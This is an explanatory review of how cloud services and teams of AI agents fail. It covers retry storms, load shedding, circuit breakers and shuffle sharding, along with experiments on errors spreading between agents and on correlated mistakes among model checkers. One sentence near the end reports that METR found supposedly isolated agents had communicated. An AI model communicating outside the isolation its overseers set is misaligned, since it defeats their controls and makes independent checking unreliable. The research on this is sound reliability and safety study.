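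Token buckets limit retries less effectively when traffic is divided among many small clients, because each client keeps its own bucket. In *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, Brooker (2022) simulated the same total traffic divided among 10, 100 and 1,000 clients. With many small clients, the buckets did not empty fast enough, and the clients behaved almost as if they had no budget. In *Retry Budgets*, Oliver (2016) describes a similar gap in the default budget of Finagle, a library for calls between services. The default allows retries of 20% of requests plus at least ten a second. A client that sends 1,000 requests a second can retry about 210 of them, but a client that sends two a second can retry every failure.

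### Dropping work that nobody is waiting for

A server can break the loop by not working on requests whose callers have given up. Callers can make this possible by sending a deadline with each request. In the payment service's four-second stall, 300 requests piled up, and about 140 of them had waited longer than the two-second timeout by the time the service resumed. With deadlines, the service could have discarded those 140 and begun returning useful answers almost at once instead of after five seconds.

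Deadlines work best when each service passes on the time that remains. If the storefront allows two seconds and the order service uses half a second, the order service gives the payment service a limit of one and a half seconds. Yanacek, in *Using load shedding to avoid overload*, describes this practice at Amazon and some of its difficulties. Servers' clocks disagree, so a deadline such as "12:00:02" may arrive at different moments on different machines. A duration such as "two seconds" avoids this, but the server starts counting only when it reads the request, which may already have waited in a network buffer. Yanacek still considers enforcing deadlines better than working on requests that no longer matter to anyone.

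Limiting the queue achieves something similar without any help from callers. A server that completes 100 requests a second for callers who wait two seconds should hold at most 200, since anything further back will be answered too late. The same rule gives a limit of 50 for the server that Isaacs and colleagues simulated, with ten requests a second and a five-second timeout. This is consistent with their results, in which the server recovered with a limit of 35 but not with 150. Engineers can also fill a limited queue completely in tests to see how the service performs at its worst. Alternatively, a server can take the newest request first, since its caller is the most likely to still be waiting, but some older requests then never get an answer.

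### Refusing requests in order of importance

Without load shedding, a service's goodput can collapse as demand passes its capacity, whereas good load shedding makes it level off. Yanacek advises engineers to test a service far past its breaking point to see whether its goodput collapses, and to assume that it will if they haven't tested it.

Refusing a request also takes work, and a forgotten line of code that logs every refusal can add much more. Google says that for simple lookups, refusing can take nearly as much work as answering. Refusals alone can then overload a server. Google therefore lets clients refuse their own requests. Once a client has attempted more than twice as many requests in the last two minutes as the server accepted, it starts dropping some new requests before they reach the network. If a server can accept 1,000 requests a second and clients attempt 10,000, about 2,000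 reach it. A stricter multiplier of 1.1 instead of 2 would let through about 1,100, but clients would take longer to notice when the server had recovered.

Google says this has worked well in practice and that, even in large overloads, servers refuse only about one request for each one they process. This is first-hand evidence from a very large operator, but Google gives no measurements. It also says the method may not suit clients that send requests only occasionally, which is also the weakness of retry budgets.

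Shedding does less damage if the server refuses the least important requests first. Google labels each request with one of four levels of importance, and the services it passes through forward the label automatically. The search suggestions that appear as someone types are near the bottom because users can do without them. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* explains that Google Search, when overloaded, can also search a smaller part of its index, so that users get somewhat worse results instead of an error.

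Amazon treats the load balancer's health check as the most important request a server gets. If an overloaded server misses the check, the load balancer stops sending it traffic and the other servers have to take over its share. The kettle shop's catalogue copies brought one another down this way. Amazon also puts requests that finish a task ahead of those that start one. If the shop accepted new orders ahead of payments for existing ones, it could spend all its capacity on new orders without completing any sales.

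Some systems cannot rank their requests. Brooker notes that in some of these, the tasks depend on one another with no clear order of importance, and in others the business will not accept the order that engineers propose.

### Cutting off a failing dependency

When a circuit breaker opens, it stops calls to a failing dependency, which gives the dependency time to recover and also protects the caller. Suppose the payment service hangs while the order service sends it 80 requests a second, each with a two-second timeout. At that rate, 160 requests would be waiting at any moment. If the order service can handle only 100 at a time, it has no room left for a customer who wants to check an old order. An open breaker makes payment requests fail immediately, so the rest of the order service keeps working and the failure doesn't spread further.

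It is hard to decide when a dependency is down and a circuit breaker should open. *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* (Brooker, 2022) gives the example of a database that stores customers A to H on one machine, I to R on another and S to Z on a third. If the first machine becomes overloaded, opening the breaker needlessly cuts off customers I to Z, but leaving it closed does nothing. With traffic evenly divided among the machines, opening it would raise the failure rate from a third to 100%.

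Michael Haken of AWS writes that Amazon uses separate circuit breakers for the parts of a dependency that tend to fail separately. Callers then have to know how the dependency is divided, which its interface is supposed to hide. The dependency's engineers can no longer reorganise it freely, because a caller's breakers may depend on the old arrangement.

Circuit breakers that block only retries avoid cutting off healthy parts of a service. In Brooker's simulation, they kept retries from adding load at high failure rates. But each client estimated the failure rate from its own few requests, so with many small clients the breakers opened too early. The Amazon Builders' Library prefers to limit retries with token buckets, because breakers make a system harder to test by switching it between two kinds of behaviour, and they can considerably lengthen recovery.

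### Cells and shuffled groups

Engineers can also limit how many customers a failure reaches. In a cell-based design, the operator runs several complete copies of a system, called *cells*, and assigns each customer to one. If the kettle shop has ten cells and one customer's request crashes every machine it reaches, nine tenths of the customers are unaffected. This works only if traffic from a failed cell stays out of the others, and Microsoft's partitions did not meet that condition.

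*Shuffle sharding* gets more protection from the same machines by giving each customer a different combination of them. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* explains it with eight servers. If the operator divides them into four fixed pairs, a harmful customer can take down one pair and affect a quarter of all customers. But eight servers can form 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 pairs. If the operator spreads customers over all 28, only those with the same pair as the harmful customer lose both servers, about 3.6% of customers.

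Another 12 of the 28 pairs share one server with the harmful customer, and the remaining 15 share none. About 43% of customers lose one of their two servers. They can carry on if their programs try the other server and it has room for the extra traffic. Shuffle sharding thus relies on retries and spare capacity, although AWS says it usually costs nothing extra.

The protection grows quickly with the number of servers. Route 53, Amazon's DNS service, has 2,048 virtual servers and assigns four to each customer's domain, which allows about 730 billion combinations. No two domains share more than two servers, so an attack that overwhelms all four of one domain's servers leaves every other domain with at least two. AWS reports that such attacks do not noticeably affect other domains, and that engineers can move the targeted domain to separate machines. It gives no outage figures, but the two-server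 limit on sharing follows from how the servers are assigned.

These designs confine failures that come from a particular customer or stay on particular machines. They do not protect against a faulty update or setting that reaches every cell, such as the blank fields that crashed Google's permission service in every region.

### The same work in good times and bad

Many lasting failures begin with a backlog, such as the expired leases in Amazon's server manager. A *constant work* design prevents the backlog by doing the same amount of work whether or not anything has happened. Haken's example is a set of servers that fetch a complete settings file every few seconds and apply it even if nothing has changed. If 1,000 servers each read the file every ten seconds, the store gets 100 reads a second, whether on a quiet day, on a day with 500 changes, or in the first minute after an outage. A server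 that has been cut off for an hour needs only the latest file, so missed updates don't build up into a backlog.

Constant work involves a lot of unnecessary reading. Haken says the stability usually justifies this, but that some systems have to respond to events. Constant work also doesn't check the content of the file. Cloudflare sent its bot-detection file to all its machines on a regular schedule, and in November 2025 it sent the oversized version on the same schedule.

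Amazon also tries to let the smaller of two groups of machines control the rate of requests between them. A control plane usually has far fewer machines than the data plane it serves, so if all the data-plane machines request information at once, they can overwhelm it, as OpenAI's monitoring service did to a control plane in 2024. If the control plane sends the information out instead, it cannot receive more requests than it can handle. It then has to keep a list of every machine and later update any that were unreachable.

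Amazon often limits traffic while an empty cache refills, or loads the most popular items before accepting customer traffic. Some services read from the database every time, even when the cache has the answer. The database must then be large enough to handle all the traffic, which costs more than running a small one behind a cache, but losing the cache can no longer overload the database.

### Who has to take part

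The measures differ in how many teams have to adopt them.

| Measure | What it interrupts | Who has to adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited queue, load shedding | Work on requests that will be answered too late | The overloaded service |
| Cells, shuffle sharding | Spread from one customer to others | The service, and any dependency its cells share |
| Constant work | Backlogs after a failure | The service that supplies the data and those that use it |
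| Backoff, retry budget | Extra load from retries | Every caller |
| Circuit breaker | Waiting on a failed dependency | One caller to protect itself, all callers to relieve the dependency |
| Deadlines and priorities passed along | Useless or unimportant work deep in a chain | Every service in the chain |

The measures in the first row fit the idea of independent services best, since a team can install them without asking anyone. Retry budgets fit less well, because the team that suffers from a retry storm usually does not control the callers, and an interface normally does not specify how often they may retry.

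Companies handle this by building the rules into software that every team uses. At Google, many systems had their own, often incompatible, ways of marking how important a request was, until the company put a single scale into its standard system for calls between services. Getting the rules into use can take a long time when the callers are customers. AWS added a token bucket to its software development kits in 2016 to limit retries. In May 2026, it announced that a retry quota would become standard in all of the kits that November, because several, including those for Python and PHP, still defaulted to an older mode without a standard quota.

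Shared software also becomes a shared dependency. A mistake in the retry code of a standard kit could reach thousands of otherwise separate programs.

### Evidence from large operators

During the Pokémon GO launch, Google served the game from a separate group of the machines that accept connections to its network, and added machines until the group could handle the traffic. The overload then moved to Niantic's own servers. With Niantic's agreement, Google limited the game traffic its load balancers accepted, which let Niantic restore normal service and add capacity. This is fairly good evidence for load shedding, because adding capacity in one place had only moved the overload, and service recovered after Google limited traffic. But it is one operator's account of an incident in which engineers changed several things.

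Netflix and Uber have invested heavily in shedding load by priority. A talk at QCon San Francisco, a software conference, describes how Netflix automatically tunes and checks its settings on hundreds of clusters. Uber replaced a system that engineers had to tune carefully by hand with one that continuously adjusts itself, InfoQ (2024) reports. Yanacek explains that fixed settings cause trouble because Amazon engineers would find the right maximum number of connections for a server under one workload, and then the workload or a dependency would change. This adoption suggests that the measures help, since companies rarely keep paying for software on this scale if it does nothing, but it does not show how many outages they prevented.

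Controlled comparisons come mainly from the studies described earlier, such as Tavori and colleagues' test of retry policies and Farahbakhsh and colleagues' model of a server that answers original requests before retries. These studies show that certain measures can break certain feedback loops. The claim about "the vast majority of failures" depends on internal records that outsiders cannot examine.

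Even with those records, it would be hard to separate the effect of the mechanisms from the effect of spare capacity. Haken says Amazon's primary strategy is to forecast demand and add machines early, with the other measures for the rare cases in which demand still exceeds capacity. A company that copied Amazon's retry budgets but ran its machines much closer to their limits should not expect the same record.

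### Refused users and hidden limits

The main drawback of these measures, besides idle machines, is that they refuse customers whom the service might have been able to help. A limit set too low turns customers away while machines are free. Amazon tries to keep such mistaken refusals at zero.

Limits on individual customers are a fairer way to refuse work when one customer causes the overload, but they do not necessarily protect the service. In an example from Google's handbook, a service has 10,000 processors, and its four largest customers may together use up to 13,000. The operator assumes that they will not all reach their limits at once. This is a sensible way to avoid waste, but it fails when something makes all the customers busy at the same time.

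Protective measures can also interfere with one another. Suppose a service adds machines when its processors are 70% busy and starts refusing requests at the same level. The refusals keep processor use down, so the new machines arrive late or never. Refusals are quick, so if a service refuses 60% of its traffic and includes those responses in its measurements, its typical response time can look excellent while customers whose requests are accepted wait far too long.

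### When the protection causes the outage

Sometimes the protective mechanism itself fails. InfoQ's *High Availability Is Not Resilience* describes a case in which a routine upgrade to an encryption standard broke the health checks on a region that was working normally. Traffic moved away from the region while the company's internal dashboards showed nothing wrong. Brooker points out that during a partial failure, different parts of a network often have conflicting information about which machines are healthy, so an automatic system may move traffic towards the broken side.

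Hochstein (2017) proposed in *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail* that once a system is fairly reliable, most of its major incidents will involve either an attempt to fix a smaller problem or a subsystem meant mainly to improve reliability. Of the three Amazon examples, one began when engineers investigated a slow billing system, another involved healthy storage servers taking themselves out of service, and the third involved a memory leak in a program that monitored server health. Later examples include the outages involving Amazon's extra Enactors and OpenAI's monitoring service. Cloudflare's outage of November 2025 fits less easily, since it began with a change to database permissions.

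*Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software* (Hochstein, August 2026) lists reliability subsystems among the risks that will contribute to incidents "until the end of time". *Failure As a Means to Build Resilient Software Systems*, an interview with Stiefel, explains the reasoning most clearly. Health checks, monitors and automatic repairs make systems more reliable but also more complex, and they can interact in ways that nobody foresaw, much as an immune system can attack the body it protects.

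Hochstein's conjecture is plausible, but it does not show that protective mechanisms do more harm than good. Suppose they cut a company's major outages in a decade from 100 to ten, and eight of those ten involve a protective mechanism that misbehaved. The mechanisms then play a part in 80% of the remaining outages, even though they have reduced the total by 90%. Hochstein does not give a count, and "improving reliability" is broad enough to cover a large part of any cloud system. He thinks the trade is worthwhile and compares these mechanisms to seat belts and anti-lock brakes, which make cars both more complex and safer.

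Testing the mechanisms together is harder than adding them. Brooker estimates that companies spend at least as much on making sure a backup system will take over correctly as on building it. Many also run *chaos experiments*, in which they deliberately shut down machines or make calls fail. Hochstein, who worked on such tools at Netflix, found them useful for getting engineers to design for the loss of a machine or a minor service. But the experiments typically cause one failure at a time, whereas real incidents combine several, and there are far too many combinations to try.

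## Experiments and experience with systems built from AI agents

Researchers also run fault-injection experiments on teams of AI agents. An *agent* here is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools and exchanging messages with other agents. A typical team divides a job among a planner, a worker and a checker, so its members are fairly similar to the bounded services that Drexler describes.

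A team of AI agents can fail because one agent passes on wrong content and the others build on it, or because the agents create more work than their machines and tools can handle. Excess load caused much of the damage in the cloud outages, but nearly all the experiments on agents are about wrong content.

### Lost messages and incomplete ones

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran agent teams more than 29,000 times and damaged some of the messages between agents. They used DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models on 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration, software repair and office work. In the basic arrangement, a planner instructed a worker, a verifier checked the worker's evidence, and a fourth agent made the final decision. In a second arrangement, one supervisor replaced the planner, verifier and decision agent. A third kept the basic chain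 but also sent the worker's evidence directly to the decision agent.

Teams with this extra route completed 53.0% of the runs in which a message was lost or damaged, while the other two arrangements completed about 3%. Much of the gap comes from the experiment's design, because five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the worker's evidence on its way to the next agent, and the simpler teams had no other copy. When the fault came before the worker had any evidence to send, the extra route made almost no difference. A run could also count as a failure for missing evidence even if its answer was right.

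Lost messages usually caused visible failures, but when a message arrived with content missing, 76.2% of the resulting failures gave no immediate sign, because the next agent accepted the message and carried on. Timeouts and retries can deal with missing answers, but they cannot detect an incomplete answer that arrives on time. The extra route also made little difference to these silent failures, which occurred in 16.6% of runs with it and 17.6% without it.

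Zhou and colleagues also tested two remedies. Resending messages and ignoring duplicates fixed the delivery faults, while checking the evidence and fetching it again fixed the faults in content. A team therefore needs both, but even together they did not help in the 18 runs of each arrangement in which the same fault reached every route to the evidence.

Switching to another language model recovered at most 4.5% of failures, while adding the extra route recovered 19.3% to 27.0%. None of the three models was among the strongest available, so a stronger one might have noticed more of the missing content.

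### What a later agent can see

An agent can correct an earlier mistake only if it has something to compare the mistake with. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this on 120 arithmetic word problems in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*. The four stages in their chain extracted the facts, set up the calculation, carried it out and formatted the answer. Each stage saw only the previous stage's output. Bu and colleagues put a false step and a wrong answer into the first stage's output.

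With Qwen3-14B, this fault cut accuracy from 57% to 21%. When the three later stages could also see the original problem, accuracy with the same fault was 60%. The other three models improved too, by 23 to 39 percentage points. Replacing the problem's words with blanks removed most of the benefit, so the later stages were using the problem's content, not just responding to a longer prompt.

Adding an inspector to the chain helped only if the inspector could see the problem the agents were solving. On two of the four models, an inspector that saw only the agents' messages changed no answers. Letting it see the problem raised accuracy by 36 to 61 points across the four models.

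This complicates the case for narrow interfaces. Drexler argues that a component cannot leak information it lacks, but withholding information also prevents the component from using it to notice a mistake.

For these problems, the chain was often not worth building. With three of the four models, a single call scored 13 to 32 points higher than a four-stage chain of the same model, even without any fault. The models were small and the problems were short enough for one call, so the result is weak evidence about work that is too large for a single agent.

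In an earlier experiment, reported in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one faulty agent into each of six teams. (They are not the Huang and colleagues who studied metastable failures.) The teams used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o to write code, solve maths problems, translate and judge texts. Performance fell by 23.7% in teams arranged as a chain, 10.5% in teams whose members all talked to one another, and 5.5% in hierarchical teams. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for the hierarchical teams, so the ranking is more reliable than the figures.

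In Zhou's experiment, the team with a supervisor did no better than the chain, probably because the supervisor heard from only one worker. The top agent in Huang's hierarchical teams could compare several agents' answers to the same question, so the protection seems to come from having a second source of information.

Huang's group also tried letting agents challenge one another and adding an inspector. In a chain of three coding agents, a faulty coder had reduced the success rate from 76.2% to 43.3%, and the two measures together brought it back to 75.0%. But in all six teams, agents tended to accept buggy code if a comment in it claimed that the bug was fixed.

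### Ten steps at 99%

Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a 99% chance of success, and one mistake ruins the result. If errors are independent, all ten steps succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so nearly one task in ten fails.

The team could add a checker that repeats each step and compares the results. If the checker is also wrong 1% of the time and the team always resolves disagreements correctly, a mistake survives only when the worker and the checker both make it. If their errors are independent, this happens in 0.01 × 0.01 of steps, or one in 10,000, and only about one task in 1,000 fails.

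The checker may share the worker's blind spots, however. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two judges make the same mistake:

both wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two judges' error rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If *ρ* is 0, the errors are independent. If *ρ* is 1 and the error rates are equal, each judge errs whenever the other does.

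Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 language models whether various claims were true, and found an average correlation of 0.25 between two models' errors. The table applies this correlation to the ten-step task, along with a higher one of 0.39 from another experiment described below.

| Checker | Steps with a surviving error | Tasks that fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 9.6% |
| Independent errors | 0.01% | 0.1% |
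| Correlation of 0.25 | 0.26% | 2.5% |
| Correlation of 0.39 | 0.40% | 3.9% |
| Exactly the same errors | 1% | 9.6% |

At a correlation of 0.25, the checker still prevents nearly three quarters of the failures, but about 25 times as many tasks fail as would if the errors were independent.

These results are only illustrative. The models in the experiment were wrong far more than 1% of the time, and the correlation may be different when errors are rare. Both models also judged the same fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues say errors may be more strongly correlated when one model checks what another has written.

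A checker from another developer's model family may make errors that are more independent but also more frequent, which can cancel the benefit of choosing it. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements from their internal activity instead of their text, the correlation between models was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them, and with a second way of reading the activity it rose slightly.

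Contradictions can reveal some errors that two models share, even when the right answers are unknown. If both models accept "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and also accept "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", they must share an error. Gorbett and colleagues could detect 30% to 78% of shared errors in text answers this way, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes. The test misses errors when both models consistently prefer the false claim.

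### More checkers, similar mistakes

Adding more checkers helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

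9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. The nine judges' majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli calculated that the majority vote would have been right on about 94% if the judges had the same individual error rates but made their errors independently. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The reference answers were the majority opinions of 100 people, who often disagreed among themselves, so some of these errors are debatable.

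*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reported a similar result on legal questions. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

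Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), so no method of voting or choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8%. Based on the correlations between pairs of models, all of them would have been expected to fail on only 2.3% of problems. Pairwise figures like those in the ten-step example can therefore understate the risk to a large group. The estimate is based on few problems, and a mistake in an answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

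Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the more accurate two models are, the more their errors tend to coincide. A stronger worker makes fewer mistakes, but an equally strong checker may miss a larger share of them. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes making agent systems reliable through redundancy and consensus. That should work better if some of the redundant answers come from sources with different weaknesses, such as a calculator or a program that runs the code.

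### Teams compared with single agents

Drexler's claim is comparative, so the performance of a single agent matters too. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of agents with single agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tasks came from six collections covering web research, finance, planning in a game, office work, software repair and command-line work. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same total computing budget. The study covered 260 combinations of model, task collection and agent arrangement.

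| Arrangement | Average success | Failures relative to one agent | Reported "error amplification" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Separate agents, with their answers merged | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents under a coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Agents that debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Coordinator and some direct discussion | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The figure of 17.2 estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produced. Separate agents did not give 17 times as many wrong answers; according to the average success rates, they failed 1.18 times as often as one agent. (The third column follows from the second. Kim and colleagues give a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for the same kind of ratio.) Once Kim and colleagues took other factors into account, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on performance.

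Results varied widely between tasks. On financial research, agents under a coordinator succeeded 63.1% of the time and a single agent 34.9%. The agents could look into regulation, company filings and operations separately, then combine what they found. On planning in the game, where each move depended on the previous one, separate agents succeeded 17.0% of the time and a single agent 56.8%. Teams also tended to help less where a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. Dividing the same work may therefore help less as models improve, although better models also make larger tasks possible.

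Agents can also fail together without passing on an error. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes the spread of errors from *miscoordination*, such as misunderstood messages and faulty handovers. In *CooperBench* (2026), agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked in pairs, with each agent adding one feature to the same software. The pairs succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent adding both features. The two agents' work can conflict even if neither makes a mistake in its own part. This resembles the failures between correct cloud systems that interpreted the same value differently.

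### How far errors travel

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied more than 1,600 recorded runs of seven agent systems on tasks such as coding and maths. Depending on the system, between 41% and 86.7% of tasks failed. The paper sorts the failures into 14 types in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. Experts who independently classified runs agreed closely (kappa 0.88). Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not remove all these failures, which fits Zhou's finding that changing the arrangement helped more than changing the model. The failure rates are out of date, however, because the systems ran on models that are now several generations old.

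These categories don't show how far an error spread, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces in 95 failed runs. The first visible symptom appeared a median of five recorded steps after the original error. In 85 of the runs, the error crossed from one part of the system to another. Most commonly, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, which then acted on it. In one of the systems studied, 90% of the failed runs contained evidence against the error, but the agents never used it.

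*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two examples from teams of agents that made forecasts. In one, the later agents in a chain gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. In the other, one agent had the right answer but gave it up under pressure to agree with the rest.

All of this is evidence against containment, but the 95 failed runs, like public post-mortems, leave out errors that the next agent caught and corrected. Zhou's experiment is more informative because it records what happened after every fault. The team still completed its task in about 10% of the runs in which a fault had visibly affected its work.

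### Predicting a team from its parts

The evidence gives more support to the idea that the spread of errors can be predicted. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how individual agents responded to errors in their input, then used those measurements to calculate how errors would spread through whole teams. They tested the predictions on six team arrangements, three Qwen models and ten sets of knowledge and reasoning tasks. The predicted ranking of conditions from least to most vulnerable had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a statistical model that did not use the agents' individual responses.

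A designer can use a good ranking to choose an arrangement, but not to predict how often it will fail. The model that Kim and colleagues fitted has the same limit. It identified the best arrangement in 87% of the cases held back for testing, but explained only about 37% of the variation in performance. Neither study examines overload.

Loops between agents can make errors grow. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models an error as an infection. In each round, an agent drops the error at a rate *δ* and passes it to each agent it talks to at a rate *β*. A small error grows if

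*β* × *λ* > *δ*,

where *λ* is the largest eigenvalue of the table of connections between agents, a measure of how strongly the connections feed back on themselves. If five agents all talk to one another, *λ* is 4. With a recovery rate of 20%, errors then grow once the rate of passing them on exceeds 5%. In a one-way chain *λ* is 0, so an error can travel to the end but cannot return and build up. This matches Haeberlen's theorem that a system without loops has no metastable states, although an error that reaches the end of a chain can still ruin the answer.

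### Overload caused by agents

There is much less evidence about agents and excess load. The strongest evidence is the laboratory experiment by Lu and colleagues, in which agent sessions kept a server failing long after a surge ended.

Retries could make such overloads worse. According to an engineer's blog, tianpan.co (2026), teams often put retries in the software development kit that calls a service, in the gateway in front of it and in the agent's own loop. With three attempts at each layer, one failing tool call could produce 27 requests. Each retry may also be expensive, because the agent resends its whole conversation. In another example on tianpan.co, four failed attempts of 8,000 tokens each use 32,000 tokens. The post describes an unnamed company whose agent wasted about $2 in 30 seconds on one conversation during an outage. That could add up across thousands of conversations, but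 the anecdote is about cost and does not show that agents brought a service down. ACM's *Preventing Retry Storms in AI-Assisted Microservices* (2026), the announcement of a talk, also warns that autonomous agents increase the danger, but it documents no case.

Limiting an agent's resources can reduce what a fault wastes, but the task may still fail. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes faults that made a model repeat one token until it reached its output limit. This happened in 11.3% of faulty runs with Qwen3.6-27B, and the agent never completed its task in those runs. It recovered from 24.4% of malformed tool calls, because it could detect the failure and retry.

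Company reports do not fill the gap. Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in one week in March 2026, including one that blocked checkout and account access for six hours. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, internal documents mentioned a "trend of incidents" linked to changes made with the help of generative AI. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools directly, and that its root cause was an engineer acting on inaccurate information, not faulty AI-written code. Even if the internal documents were right, AI would have contributed to a bad change; agents would not have flooded a service with requests.

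Outages at AI companies can also have ordinary causes. A monitoring service set off OpenAI's 2024 outage. On 4 March 2026, a scheduling system at OpenAI applied a large batch of pending infrastructure changes at once, which reduced capacity for running models and disrupted the API for about half an hour.

The lack of documented cases may mean that overloads caused by agents are rare, or that operators do not recognise them, since a request from an agent can look just like one from any other program. In its guidance for agent systems, AWS warns of teams building recovery measures for each component but never testing them in combination, which could hide such failures until they are serious.

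### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Very large teams of agents can succeed at difficult work. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours to find OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A computer has checked the proof.

In this work, the agents or their tools must have caught many mistakes, or avoided them far more reliably than the agents in the ten-step example. If a proof had 1,000 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, and nobody corrected anything, the whole proof would be right about once in 23,000 attempts.

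Mathematics has an unusually good checking tool in the *proof checker*, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so it does not share a language model's blind spots. It doesn't matter how many agents pursued a wrong idea, as long as their work stays out of the final proof. Software tests offer some of the same protection, but only for the cases someone thought to test. For legal advice or a business plan, the available checker is often another language model or a busy person.

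One success does not give a failure rate for large teams or show how far mistakes spread before something stopped them. Designers also cannot assume that agents are isolated, because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated. Agents that communicate can copy one another's mistakes, so a calculation that treats their errors as independent may be too optimistic even if they use different models.

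## Whether lessons from cloud outages apply to AI services

Applying lessons from overloaded cloud services to AI agents that pass on wrong content requires a reason to think that systems made of parts behave alike, whatever the parts do. Herbert Simon and Charles Perrow looked for such reasons long before cloud services or language models existed.

### Simon's case for separate parts

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, describes two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each and whose customers keep telephoning. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and makes a watch from ten of the larger ones. An interruption costs him only the unit in his hands. If each part carries a 1% chance of interruption, Tempus completes about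 44 of every million watches he starts. Simon estimates that a watch takes him 4,000 times as long as it takes Hora. (An exact calculation gives about 2,000, which hardly weakens the point.)

The story explains that complex things often consist of smaller stable ones because things built any other way rarely had time to form. It does not show that Hora's finished watches break less often. It also assumes that failures stay contained, since a telephone call never damages the units he has already finished.

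Simon also gives the example of a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each, which takes about 50 billion billion attempts to open by trial and error. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, it takes about 500. Testing components one at a time reduces the work in the same way, provided that the right setting for one does not depend on the others. The right setting for a timeout often does. A two-second timeout may suit the order service when the payment queue is short but start a retry storm when the queue is long.

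Simon calls a system *nearly decomposable* if its parts interact strongly within each subsystem and only weakly between subsystems. He imagines a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles within each room. The cubicles in a room reach the same temperature within hours, but the rooms take days to even out. In the short run, each room behaves almost independently of the others.

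The kettle shop resembles this building on an ordinary day, but it may not during a failure, because its connections change. A wall conducts the same amount of heat per degree of temperature difference however hot the room gets, whereas a caller that starts retrying can send several times its usual traffic. Heat also spreads out as it travels, so a warm room cannot make its neighbour warmer than itself, but retries multiply from layer to layer.

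Simon calls near decomposability "a rather strong property", common in nature but rare among all the systems one could imagine. He gives consumption as an exception because it has strong links to most other parts of the economy. Google's permission service had a similar position among Google's products, and a language model that thousands of services use would have one too.

### Perrow's accidents and the reply to them

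Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) classifies systems by how their parts interact and how much slack they have. Interactions are *linear* if they follow a planned sequence, as on an assembly line, and *complex* if parts can interact in ways nobody planned. Coupling is *loose* if people have time and substitutes to deal with a fault, and *tight* if they do not. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, gives a dam as an example of a linear but tightly coupled system. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can stand in for an absent one.

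Perrow expects the worst accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, where small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw and spread before anyone can stop them. He calls these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, four failures coincided, one of them in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of these failures alone, but the combination produced readings that were correct yet misleading. The operators followed their training, and more than half the core melted.

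A large cloud system has many of the warning signs listed in the entry, including shared connections, feedback loops, indirect information and little slack. The theory provides less information about how often such a system will fail. According to the entry, even the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl were not accidents of this type, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes.

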